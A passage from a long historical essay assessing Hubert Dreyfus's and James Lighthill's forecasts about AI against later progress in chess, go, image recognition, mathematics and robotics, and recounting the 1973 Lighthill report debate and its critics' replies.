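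In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took this further by training a network on ten million chess games in which a conventional program had scored the moves. The network chose moves without looking ahead, and in fast online games against people it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its judgment depended on the counting out that the conventional program had done, but a human master's intuition also comes from years of working out variations.

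These networks don't perceive the board quite as people do. Another group of researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a go program much stronger than any person. It found that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones arranged in a ring, missing a danger that most club players would see. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used this weakness to win 14 games out of 15. Dreyfus's sentence about games that people can always win was therefore still true of go seven years after machines had overtaken the professionals.

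### Print and pictures

Dreyfus listed some form of pattern recognition in each of his four areas. He expected computers to recognize typed print but not varied and distorted patterns, which he placed in area II.

Handwriting was the first of these harder patterns that computers learned to recognize. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten postal codes, and by the late 1990s American banks were using its successors to read cheques. The network learned by adjusting its weights on thousands of examples until its answers were mostly right, without anyone writing rules for identifying each digit.

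Recognising photographs took longer. In a yearly contest called ImageNet, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto missed the right answer 15% of the time, while the next best entry missed it 26% of the time. By 2015 a Microsoft network was missing it only 3.6% of the time. A researcher who tried the task after practising got about 5% wrong.

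Those photographs were mostly clear, but Dreyfus had written about distorted patterns, and people kept their lead on these for a few more years. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues added several kinds of visual noise to pictures and found that people coped much better than networks. A network trained on one kind of noise could handle that kind but often failed on another. In 2021 Geirhos and another team repeated the comparison with networks trained on far larger collections of pictures, and the best of them did better than people on most of the distortions.

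Dreyfus was right that lists of features written by programmers wouldn't solve the problem. But the machines that did solve it were digital computers.

### Mathematics

The early claims for machine mathematics deserved Dreyfus's scorn. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's geometry program for what he took to be a new proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The usual school proof draws a line down the middle of the triangle. The program instead compared the triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and both triangles have the same angle at A, so they match exactly and the angle at B equals the angle at C. Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it in about 300 AD.

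A computer first helped to settle a famous problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. They had worked out the strategy themselves, so this wasn't what Simon had predicted. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof by itself. After running for eight days, it solved a problem from the 1930s about whether three particular equations define the algebra used in logic. It worked by applying rules and searching, much as Simon had imagined, but it had few successors of comparable importance.

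Progress then became extremely fast. In July 2025 AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026).

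On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most branches of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Of the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. This matters for Dreyfus's argument because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying huge numbers of cases, but trying cases can't prove a statement about infinitely many things.

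Some mathematicians recognized their own ideas in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. It appears in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Using such a trick requires recognizing what two dissimilar problems have in common. Dreyfus called this telling the essential from the accidental, and thought a programmer would always have to do it for the machine.

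On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had stated it in Lean's standard library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

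*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore resembles the partnership that Dreyfus recommended, although he had expected the machine to do only the detailed calculation. The October results fit his account much less well.

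djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that within a few months AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems, and that this has no precedent in the history of science. Dreyfus's caution about hard mathematics held for about sixty years, and then events overtook it very quickly. By this time the pessimists were the ones getting dates wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week earlier.

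### Everyday activity

Area II was the one that Dreyfus cared about most. His own example of betting on horses has an instructive sequel. In 1994 Bill Benter described the program with which he had been betting in Hong Kong. It estimated each horse's chances from past races and knew nothing of allergies or quarrels. But Benter had found that he did better by combining its estimate with the one implied by the public's bets. In simplified form, each horse's score is

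(program's estimate)^a × (public's estimate)^b

and dividing by the total of all the scores gives its chance of winning. Past races determine the weights a and b. Suppose that both are ½, and that in a race between two horses the program gives the first a 60% chance and the public gives it 30%. The scores are √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.42 and √(0.4 × 0.7) = 0.53, so its combined chance is about 44%.

If a few people at the stables know that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner, they will bet on another horse and the odds will move. Through the odds, the program then takes account of the quarrel without having any record of it. Dreyfus was right that nobody could list all the relevant facts, but he overlooked that a machine could use the behaviour of people who know them. Benter made a fortune this way. Large language models do something similar on a much larger scale when they learn from text.

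Such models have mastered much of area II, including explaining riddles, working on vaguely stated requests and translating. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was which. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a particular personality. Five minutes of small talk is a limited test, and manner alone can fool judges, but even small talk has the controlled vagueness of ordinary conversation, which Dreyfus had said no digital computer could handle at all.

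Physical work in the home has proved much harder. In a 2025 contest called BEHAVIOR, programs had to control a simulated robot through 50 household chores from start to finish. The winning team scored 26%, with credit for partly finished work. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have human operators control it remotely for chores it couldn't yet do. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an operator controlled it throughout, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

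Dreyfus's pessimism about area II has lasted longest in housework, where a robot has to deal with things that text seldom describes, such as how a wet plate slips. But the contest and the reporter's visit showed only what robots could do in one year, and they don't prove a permanent limit any more than the chess programs of 1960 did. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence had already tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in.

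### How late were Simon's predictions?

Simon's four predictions were all due in 1967, and none came true on time. The table lists the earliest event that a reasonable judge might accept as fulfilling each prediction, and a later one where the first is doubtful.

| Prediction | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years |
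| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | McCune's program in 1996, or the results of October 2026 | 29 or 59 years |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | David Cope's program in the 1990s, on a generous reading | About 30 years |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about them | It hasn't happened | 59 years so far |

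Cope, an American composer, wrote a program that analysed a composer's works and produced new pieces in the same style. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by the program and one by a music professor, Steve Larson. The listeners thought Bach had written the program's piece and the program had written Larson's. They weren't critics, however, and much of the value of a good Bach imitation comes from Bach's own work.

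Simon's prediction about psychology came partly true in a loose sense, since many psychologists from the 1960s on described the mind as processing information. But most of their theories still took the form of verbal accounts or statistical relationships. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices by people in 160 experiments. It usually predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models did. Centaur is a program about human behaviour, but nobody can yet read a theory from its weights, so it gives Simon's forecast little support.

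Dreyfus was right to doubt all four dates. The delays are so long that no plausible reading of the predictions would rescue them.

### Did he reject digital computers or only symbolic AI?

In 1965, Dreyfus made claims about the limits of digital computers themselves, although people who defend his record often say that he attacked only symbolic AI. Discussing machines that could handle the tasks in area II, he wrote, "We contend that such machines could not be digital computers". He also wrote that the digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition".

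Dreyfus may have gone so far because he wasn't thinking about the alternative to handwritten rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, had made perceptrons famous in the late 1950s and simulated them on a digital computer, but none of the 43 works in Dreyfus's bibliography is by Rosenblatt. Nearly all the programs Dreyfus discussed followed handwritten rules, so he could easily treat the limits of such programs as limits of the computer itself.

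Dreyfus then shifted his emphasis from the computer to the body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided his opponents' outlook into four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be put into such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts. He argued instead that people act sensibly because they have bodies and needs and are always in some situation that already matters to them. A thirsty person notices a glass of water without consulting a rule about relevance. This argument still counts against a computer on a desk, but more because the computer lacks a body and needs than because it is digital.

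By the 1980s neural networks were popular again, and Dreyfus had to take a position on them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which he wrote with his brother, described two rival programmes from the 1950s. Newell and Simon wanted to represent the world in symbols, while Rosenblatt wanted a device that would acquire its own abilities. The brothers wrote that Rosenblatt could build this device or "simulate such a device on a digital computer". They raised no objection to simulating it, which was a clear change from Dreyfus's position in 1965.

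They blamed the defeat of the networks largely on Minsky and Papert. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), the two MIT researchers proved that a perceptron with a single layer can't do certain simple tasks. The smallest example is a unit that should switch on if exactly one of two points is lit. Let the points have weights v and w, and let the unit switch on when the total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when neither point is lit, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either point alone, so v > t and w > t. But then

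v + w > 2t ≥ t

and the unit also switches on when both points are lit, which is wrong. A network with a layer of units in between can do the task easily. Minsky and Papert guessed that such extensions would be "sterile", and most researchers treated the guess as if it were part of the proof. Papert had accused Dreyfus of declaring things impossible because he couldn't think how to do them, and here Papert came close to the same mistake.

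Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that both programmes had "deep, unrecognized problems" and that it had been too early to give up on either. They didn't claim that Rosenblatt had been right all along. They doubted that networks would generalize as people do, because what counts as a sensible generalization depends on human concerns. They thought a network would require something like our needs, emotions and body to learn this from its own experience.

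In 1992 the brothers illustrated the problem with a story about an army that trained a network to detect tanks among trees. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Nobody has found a record of this experiment, and it may never have happened, but later networks made similar mistakes. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays could identify which hospital a picture came from, and seemed to use this in their predictions.

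In a 2007 paper on why AI inspired by Heidegger had failed, Dreyfus praised Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who modelled the brain as a system that settles into patterns of activity. He argued that even a computer model of this kind would need a detailed description of a body and motives like ours before anything could matter to it. He thought this wildly impractical, but he no longer claimed that a digital computer was the wrong sort of machine. His final objection was therefore to AI's methods, because he thought a machine without something like a human body and human needs wouldn't learn to act intelligently in the human world. He died in April 2017, two months before Google researchers introduced the transformer.

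### Do neural networks prove him right?

Dreyfus thought that symbolic AI's decline had settled the matter. "I figure I won and it's over," he said in 2007. He had a good case on method. He had argued that people don't use explicit rules for most of what they do, and the machines that eventually managed these tasks don't use rules that anybody wrote down. In the 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers described an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is not much evidence, but the chess network that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead makes it more plausible that Kaplan was choosing good moves without calculating them.

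Dreyfus had also quoted a remark by Shannon in 1965 that has held up very well. Shannon expected machines for translation and recognition to be organized so that "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This fairly describes most units in a neural network. But Shannon and Dreyfus expected a new type of computer, whereas neural networks came as software for the existing type.

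The case against Dreyfus is that all these networks run on digital computers. A language model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. These numbers are the kind of separate, definite data that Dreyfus thought could never convey an ambiguous situation. The model then does only arithmetic, and the vagueness is in what the numbers represent, as Papert had said it could be.

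In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus argued that a computer solving the equations for a chemical solution only simulates the solution and doesn't process the same information. A defender could argue that a language model might likewise be a non-digital sort of device that a digital computer happens to simulate. This distinction may still matter to a theory of mind, but it can't justify his forecast about what digital computers would do, because he had considered simulation and dismissed it. His reasons were that nobody knew the equations of the brain and that solving them would take too long. Neural networks avoided both difficulties. Their designers didn't need the brain's equations, since training found weights that worked.

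Some philosophers still defend the argument about the body. In 2020 Ragnar Fjelland drew on Dreyfus to argue that computers can't reach general intelligence because they don't grow up, have bodies or take part in a culture. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached a second edition in 2025. Dreyfus had granted that equations could in principle describe the brain, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can model such a complex system well enough to run it on a computer. They conclude that machines will never match human intelligence.

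If they are right, nobody will copy a mind by simulating a brain. A machine might still do what a mind does in some other way, as the mathematical results of 2026 show for one very demanding field. Fjelland's argument has a related weakness. Language models have no bodies, but they learn from the writing of people who do, and who write constantly about thirst, pain and what matters to them. A model can pick up human standards of relevance from this writing, at least well enough to hold a conversation. Dreyfus and his brother had assumed that a machine would have to share our needs to learn such standards. This turned out to be wrong for language, but the question is still open for housework.

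### The verdict of 2014

The most careful published assessment of Dreyfus as a forecaster is by Armstrong and colleagues, who examined his 1965 paper alongside four other famous predictions and called his work "very prescient". In their view, he was right about the pattern of early success followed by difficulty, the importance of context and unconscious processes, and how differently people and machines worked. They compared him with the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. A sensible reader would have wrongly trusted the organizers, who were experts with a concrete plan, over Dreyfus, who was an outsider. Armstrong and colleagues added that Dreyfus might have changed the field for the better if he had been less hostile to it.

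They also faulted him for making his predictions too extreme, above all in his remarks about a nearby boundary and non-digital machines. They could cite computers that won at chess, translated most passages understandably and beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2014 these looked like a few exceptions to a largely correct analysis. Computers have since also succeeded at Go, reliable image recognition, fluent conversation and research mathematics, so the exaggeration now looks like a much bigger part of his paper.

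Armstrong and colleagues' praise for Dreyfus's treatment of ambiguity has dated most. They cited it as an example of his being right for the right reasons, and it explains well why the programs of the 1960s failed. But Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not handle ambiguity, and they now handle it routinely. His distrust of heuristics, which Armstrong and colleagues listed among his minor errors, looks better than it did. In chess, full search beat searching only selected moves, and in go and language, learning from examples beat handwritten rules.

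They were also somewhat generous to Dreyfus about chess, crediting him with seeing that decent programs were still a long way off. Master-level programs were a long way off, but he lost to a program that played like a decent amateur less than two years after his paper appeared.

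## What did the Lighthill report say, and how did AI researchers answer?

AI researchers could dismiss Dreyfus as a philosopher who didn't understand computers, but they had to answer James Lighthill. He was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and was advising the people who decided how much public money British AI would get.

### The commission

The applications that prompted the report, some of them expensive, went to the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities. According to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*, the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were both pressing for money to buy American computers. The Council already had specialist advice from its committees, so its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted a general opinion from someone outside AI who had worked across mathematics, engineering and biology.

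Lighthill finished his report in July 1972 and described it as a lay person's "highly personal view" after two months of reading, letters and conversations. According to *What is science for?*, he charged £491.40 for 39 full days at £12.60 a day.

Lighthill was an outsider to AI, but he may not have been neutral. *What is science for?* argues that the Council steered him towards its own concerns from the start, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He had delayed his famous 1952 paper on aerodynamic sound for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He was likely to be unsympathetic to a field whose leaders said they were studying intelligence for its own sake.

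The Council published the report in April 1973 in a volume called *Artificial Intelligence*, after removing Lighthill's comments on particular British projects. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume, which includes replies by four other scientists: Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex; Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge; and Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie, feuding colleagues at Edinburgh. Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, and Michie had founded Britain's oldest AI group.

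### Two subjects and a bridge

Lighthill divided AI into three categories according to their long-term aims:

- **A, advanced automation**, aims to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system**, aims to explain how people and animals see, remember, learn and use language, by building computer models and comparing them with observations.
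- **B, building robots**, is the "bridge" between the other two. By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. A chess program is a robot in this sense, but a welding machine in a car factory is not.

His case against category B has four steps:

1. Automation and the study of the nervous system have clear aims, but very different ones.
2. Building robots is worthwhile mainly for what it contributes to those two.
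3. It has contributed little, and its own general-purpose programs have failed.
4. Automation therefore belongs with engineering, and the study of the nervous system with biology and psychology. Nothing holds AI together as a single field.

He also wondered why anyone would want to build robots. He suggested that men might do so to compensate for being unable to give birth, which would explain why their robots played with bricks and looked at picture books. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

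Lighthill's classification probably came from Michie, one of the people it hurt most. In a survey for the Council in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a "bridge" marked with a question mark between them. *What is science for?* concludes that Lighthill must have based his classification on this drawing, directly or indirectly.

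### Twenty-five years of disappointment

Lighthill dated the start of the field to a 1947 paper by Alan Turing and found that most researchers admitted they were disappointed with what the field had achieved since.

In automation, he compared AI with conventional engineering. A British company had satisfied the authorities that its automatic landing system for aircraft would fail less than once in ten million landings, and AI researchers had nothing comparable. They had got machines to read print, but with unexpected difficulty, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. For machine translation, he relied on the ALPAC review and saw no sign of improvement since 1966.

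Lighthill judged the study of the nervous system more favourably. He thought computer models had helped psychologists rule out theories that could not work, although biologists had made some of the best discoveries about vision without computer models.

Lighthill thought robot building had done worst. Machines with a camera and an arm needed a great deal of computing to tell apart simple objects against a plain background, and their coordination was far worse than a person's. Chess programs played at the level of experienced amateurs in English county clubs. Yet scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He thought it fair to judge such forecasts by how earlier ones had turned out.

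Sutherland objected that a field's wilder forecasts are irrelevant to the value of its results. He is right about the value of any program, including Winograd's. But the Council had to decide what to fund next, and it had good reason to discount new promises if the same people had been far too optimistic before.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, even though the United States did at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. Michie said that McCarthy, Minsky and others were on Lighthill's list of about fifty people only because Lighthill had read their work. Sutherland added that anyone who visited MIT would find researchers far from disenchanted. Lighthill's report cites almost no specific papers, so readers could not check how widespread the disappointment was. These objections weaken his account of the mood in AI, but they don't show that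 the robots worked better than he said.

### Why some programs worked

Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities that also limits chess programs. He was thinking of programs that store many facts and must find the few that solve a problem together. Suppose that a solution requires five facts. A program that knows 100 facts can choose five of them in

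100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 / 120 = 75,287,520

ways. With 1,000 facts the number is about 8.25 million million. The program has ten times as much knowledge but about 110,000 times as many combinations to try. A general method that works well in a small demonstration may therefore be useless for anything larger.

The programs that did succeed had large amounts of human knowledge about one subject built into them. Lighthill's favourite was Dendral, which worked out the structure of a chemical from the masses of its fragments. It used detailed built-in information about how molecules break up to rule out most structures and rank the rest by plausibility. In chess, he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the rules for scoring a position, and credited the machine with speed and reliability.

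He knew of one apparent counterexample, a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. It held a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It obeyed commands, asked about ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis so much that he devoted a postscript of several pages to it. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider range of subjects.

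The programs of 1972 fitted Lighthill's pattern, in which success depended on human knowledge. His opponents mostly accepted this but disagreed with him about what it meant. Lighthill thought that people deserved the credit for such successes and that the hope of general intelligence had suffered a "serious setback". Sutherland replied that the researchers were trying to find out exactly how to put knowledge into a program and how to get the program to use it at the right moment. They therefore saw Dendral as evidence of a problem worth studying.

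### What he expected by the end of the century

In the last part of the report, Lighthill looked 25 years ahead, to about 1997. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. The table sorts his forecasts by type of claim and notes how firmly he made each one.

| Claim | Forecast | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some areas of automation, and research on the nervous system, will make substantial progress | Expected |
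| Timing | Not every area of automation will have a striking success | Expected |
| Timing | General-purpose robots will fall short of their builders' grander aims | "May well" |
| Timing | Robot building will lose prestige and then funding | Possible loss of prestige, after which funding "will" fall |
| Timing | AI will split up, with useful robot projects joining automation or psychology | Expected, slowly at first |
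| Timing | Psychologists and neurobiologists will value computers more, and better knowledge of the brain will make AI forecasts more modest | "May" for the first part, "may, perhaps" for the second |
| Method | Automation will become more specialized and advance fastest where researchers know a practical problem in detail and work with control engineers | Expected |
| Method | Factory assembly will be among the most promising areas | "May well" |
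| Method | Theorem-proving programs will benefit from closer study of how mathematicians work, and scientific databases from techniques that suit their particular data | Expected |
| Method | Models of the nervous system will succeed to the extent that they draw on psychology and neurobiology | Expected |
| Method | Theory and programming languages can advance through practical automation and general computing laboratories | Stated as possible |
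| Limits | Clever software may never reproduce the brain's ability to organize itself | "May" |

Earlier in the report, Lighthill had also written that programs able to hold a large body of knowledge and organize it by learning should not be expected in the twentieth century, a view he attributed to most people who had studied the question. He thought the 1970s were "not the right decade" to start developing teaching programs that would converse with pupils in ordinary language.

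Lighthill was more careful than Bar-Hillel or Dreyfus. He wrote that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", which is a claim about timing. His only claim about limits takes up half a sentence and is hedged with "may". His central claim, about method, was that general techniques would keep failing and that specialized ones, built with a lot of human knowledge, would keep succeeding. Most of the forecasts in the table follow from this claim.

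Lighthill's forecast about funding is unusual because his readers could make it come true. He acknowledged that the Council's decisions would substantially influence the future of British AI.

### Was AI a subject of its own?

Sutherland, Michie and John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had helped to found the field, attacked the second step of Lighthill's argument, the assumption that robot building has to justify itself by helping automation or biology. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at discovering what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical and whether or not any animal uses them. He pointed out that Lighthill had given no reason to think this science was not worthwhile.

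Michie made the same point with an example from Lighthill's own field. Aerodynamics connects the engineer's design of aircraft with the zoologist's study of bird flight, because the theory applies to both. A wind tunnel is only equipment for testing that theory, so building one is not the real bridge between the two fields. He argued that robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) defined the goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found".

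The comparison with wind tunnels is good but imperfect, because engineers had usable equations for aerodynamics, whereas Michie admitted that the theory of intelligence was at "a primitive stage". Wind tunnels would seem less sensible if nobody had found any laws of airflow after 25 years.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, gave the fullest argument that such a theory was possible. He claimed that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Playing chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", and any solver has to pick out the relevant information and divide a large problem into smaller ones. If so, researchers can study these requirements without studying brains or building anything useful. Lighthill's three categories did not include this work, which McCarthy regarded as the main business of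 AI.

Chess only partly supports McCarthy's argument, because a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, while programs considered many thousands. Both look ahead, but so differently that a theory covering both may not explain much about either. Still, McCarthy only needed to show that the question was open, because Lighthill had not considered it.

Lighthill had a partial answer to this objection. He wrote that the theory of computation could "forge ahead" in general computing laboratories, which served many purposes besides AI. Researchers there could study search procedures or programming languages, but they would have little reason to study what a machine must know about physical objects or people's intentions to handle everyday situations. The objection is therefore the most damaging one to Lighthill's argument, although it doesn't affect his evidence that general-purpose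 programs had done badly.

Longuet-Higgins was closer to Lighthill's position. He agreed that AI was worth pursuing as science mainly because it could explain human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work. But he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware. Understanding a computer requires knowing its programs as well as its circuits, and Longuet-Higgins thought the most valuable models would be programs that expressed theories of language and vision. He also sympathized with Sutherland's redefinition of category B, because reading an aunt's handwriting and finding a theorem seem to involve the same general skill of bringing together a wide range of knowledge "in a flash". Bushell's description of him as "firmly on Lighthill's side" is therefore a little too simple.

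Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. He doubted that there was any field between studying intelligent behaviour in people and animals and making machines do complicated, useful things, except perhaps making them do complicated, useless things. But he warned the Council against treating AI as either a "Bad Thing" or a "Good Thing". He thought it would be disastrous to punish sound projects for being called AI, and just as bad to give projects privileged access to money for the same reason.

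### What had robot building contributed?

Lighthill's third step was easier to check, because it concerned what other fields had taken from category B. Sutherland claimed that nearly all the borrowing had been by automation and psychology from basic AI, the opposite of what Lighthill suggested. His main examples were programming languages. Newell, Shaw and Simon had invented list processing, which lets a program build and rearrange lists of any length without reserving storage in advance. Michie mentioned that McCarthy's work on the AI language LISP had also led to "if… then… else" expressions in ALGOL 60, a general-purpose language.

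Lighthill had already acknowledged the value of these languages. Needham thought the claims for them went too far. He said programmers had long used backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries something else. Sutherland had also credited recent AI work with the insight that a machine can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had come across this idea sixteen years earlier in work on computers and language, and it wasn't new then.

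McCarthy's review mostly supports Needham here. He thought AI's practical contributions had been significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas, and that people could have developed many of these contributions without AI in mind. Such spin-offs are a poor argument for funding a field, because the Council could have paid for better programming languages directly.

The defenders had a better case in psychology. Sutherland, himself a psychologist, said that researchers were using AI's ways of describing patterns and linking concepts in memory. He also noticed that Lighthill gave only one specific example of success in the study of the nervous system, the discovery that people briefly store what they have just seen. The idea came from computer science, but psychologists had confirmed it by experiment without writing any programs, so the example did not show that computer models of the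 brain were more productive than robots.

Sutherland also defended building physical robots, on the grounds that people who typed descriptions of a scene into a computer did much of the work of seeing without noticing. Researchers discovered how messy real images are only when they connected a camera and found that shadows can look like edges and that some real edges don't show up. Lighthill had counted this difficulty as a failure of robotics, but one could equally call it a finding about vision.

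### Could general methods beat the explosion?

Sutherland thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against category B. He and McCarthy both replied that AI researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. McCarthy added that Lighthill oddly used "heuristic" for any program that contained a lot of human knowledge, when the word meant a device for reducing the explosion. McCarthy admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems.

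Having known about an obstacle for a long time is not an answer to it. The important question is whether there are general principles for overcoming it or whether researchers have to start again with every subject. Lighthill suspected that there were no such principles. Needham largely agreed but pointed to an exception, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had published in 1968.

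Suppose that a program is looking for the shortest road from Cambridge to Edinburgh. For every route that it has partly explored, it calculates

f = g + h

where g is the distance along the road so far and h is the straight-line distance still to go. It always extends the route with the smallest f. No road is shorter than a straight line, so f is never more than the true length of any complete route that starts this way. If the program now selects a complete route of 330 miles, every unfinished route has an f of at least 330 and cannot turn out shorter. The program can stop, often without having looked at most of the map.

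The proof applies beyond roads to any problem in which one can estimate the remaining distance, or whatever else is being minimized, without ever overestimating it. It is therefore a general principle about heuristics of the kind that Lighthill doubted. But it guarantees only that the answer is right. If the estimate is poor, the program may still have to examine an enormous number of routes, and the proof provides no way to find a good estimate for a new subject. Sutherland conceded that no one could yet see how to get a program to create its own heuristics.

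He called Lighthill's view that heuristics would fail with large amounts of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet tell. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the opposite view. The evidence available in 1972 favoured Lighthill's view of existing programs but didn't settle what better ones might do.

McCarthy also answered two of Lighthill's examples. One was the automatic landing system, which had radio signals to guide it and a straight, cleared runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, and avoid the cows and potholes on it, would need AI. This is a good reply, because the two problems are so different that we can infer little about one from success with the other.

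On chess, McCarthy said that Lighthill was wrong to attribute a program's skill to how it scored positions. Experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play. His forecasts were less accurate. He thought master-level chess would probably require programs to recognize general patterns flexibly, but Deep Blue later won largely by examining far more positions. He had also bet £250 that programs would play better than experienced amateurs by 1978.

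### What the defenders admitted

Sutherland defended AI as a field, but he thought that Britain had little first-class basic work in it and that much of the British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately. He recommended that the Council send young researchers to the United States, buy a computer that could run American programs, and support the few people of real promise for five to seven years. Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group and so had a stake in the question, rejected this view of British research but agreed about the computer.

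McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he also listed faults in the field. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do a new trick and publishes the fact without explaining what made it possible. He also criticized colleagues who had invented general schemes for intelligence and promised results by certain dates. He judged AI "only moderately successful", with faster progress than most social sciences and slower progress than many physical ones. His view of what researchers had achieved was not very different from Lighthill's, but the two disagreed about whether that record was a reason to continue.

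### The debate at the Royal Institution

Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Michie's department in 1970, in a London lecture theatre for the BBC series *Controversy*. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* dates the debate to June 1973. Cole (2017) explains that the series had a scientist defend a provocative thesis against a panel and an audience, and that it was unusual for television to show scientists disagreeing face to face.

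The BBC's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence. This sounds much more like a claim about limits than anything in his report, because "mirage" implies that the goal can never be reached, and the report had said only that it was remote.

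Gregory's research gave him a reason to oppose Lighthill's division of the field. He had long argued that seeing is a kind of guessing, in which the brain uses stored knowledge to interpret incomplete evidence from the eyes. On this view, a robot with a camera can test a theory of perception, so building one can be part of psychology. Lighthill accepted this in principle but thought such work belonged with psychology and did not need a separate field of AI.

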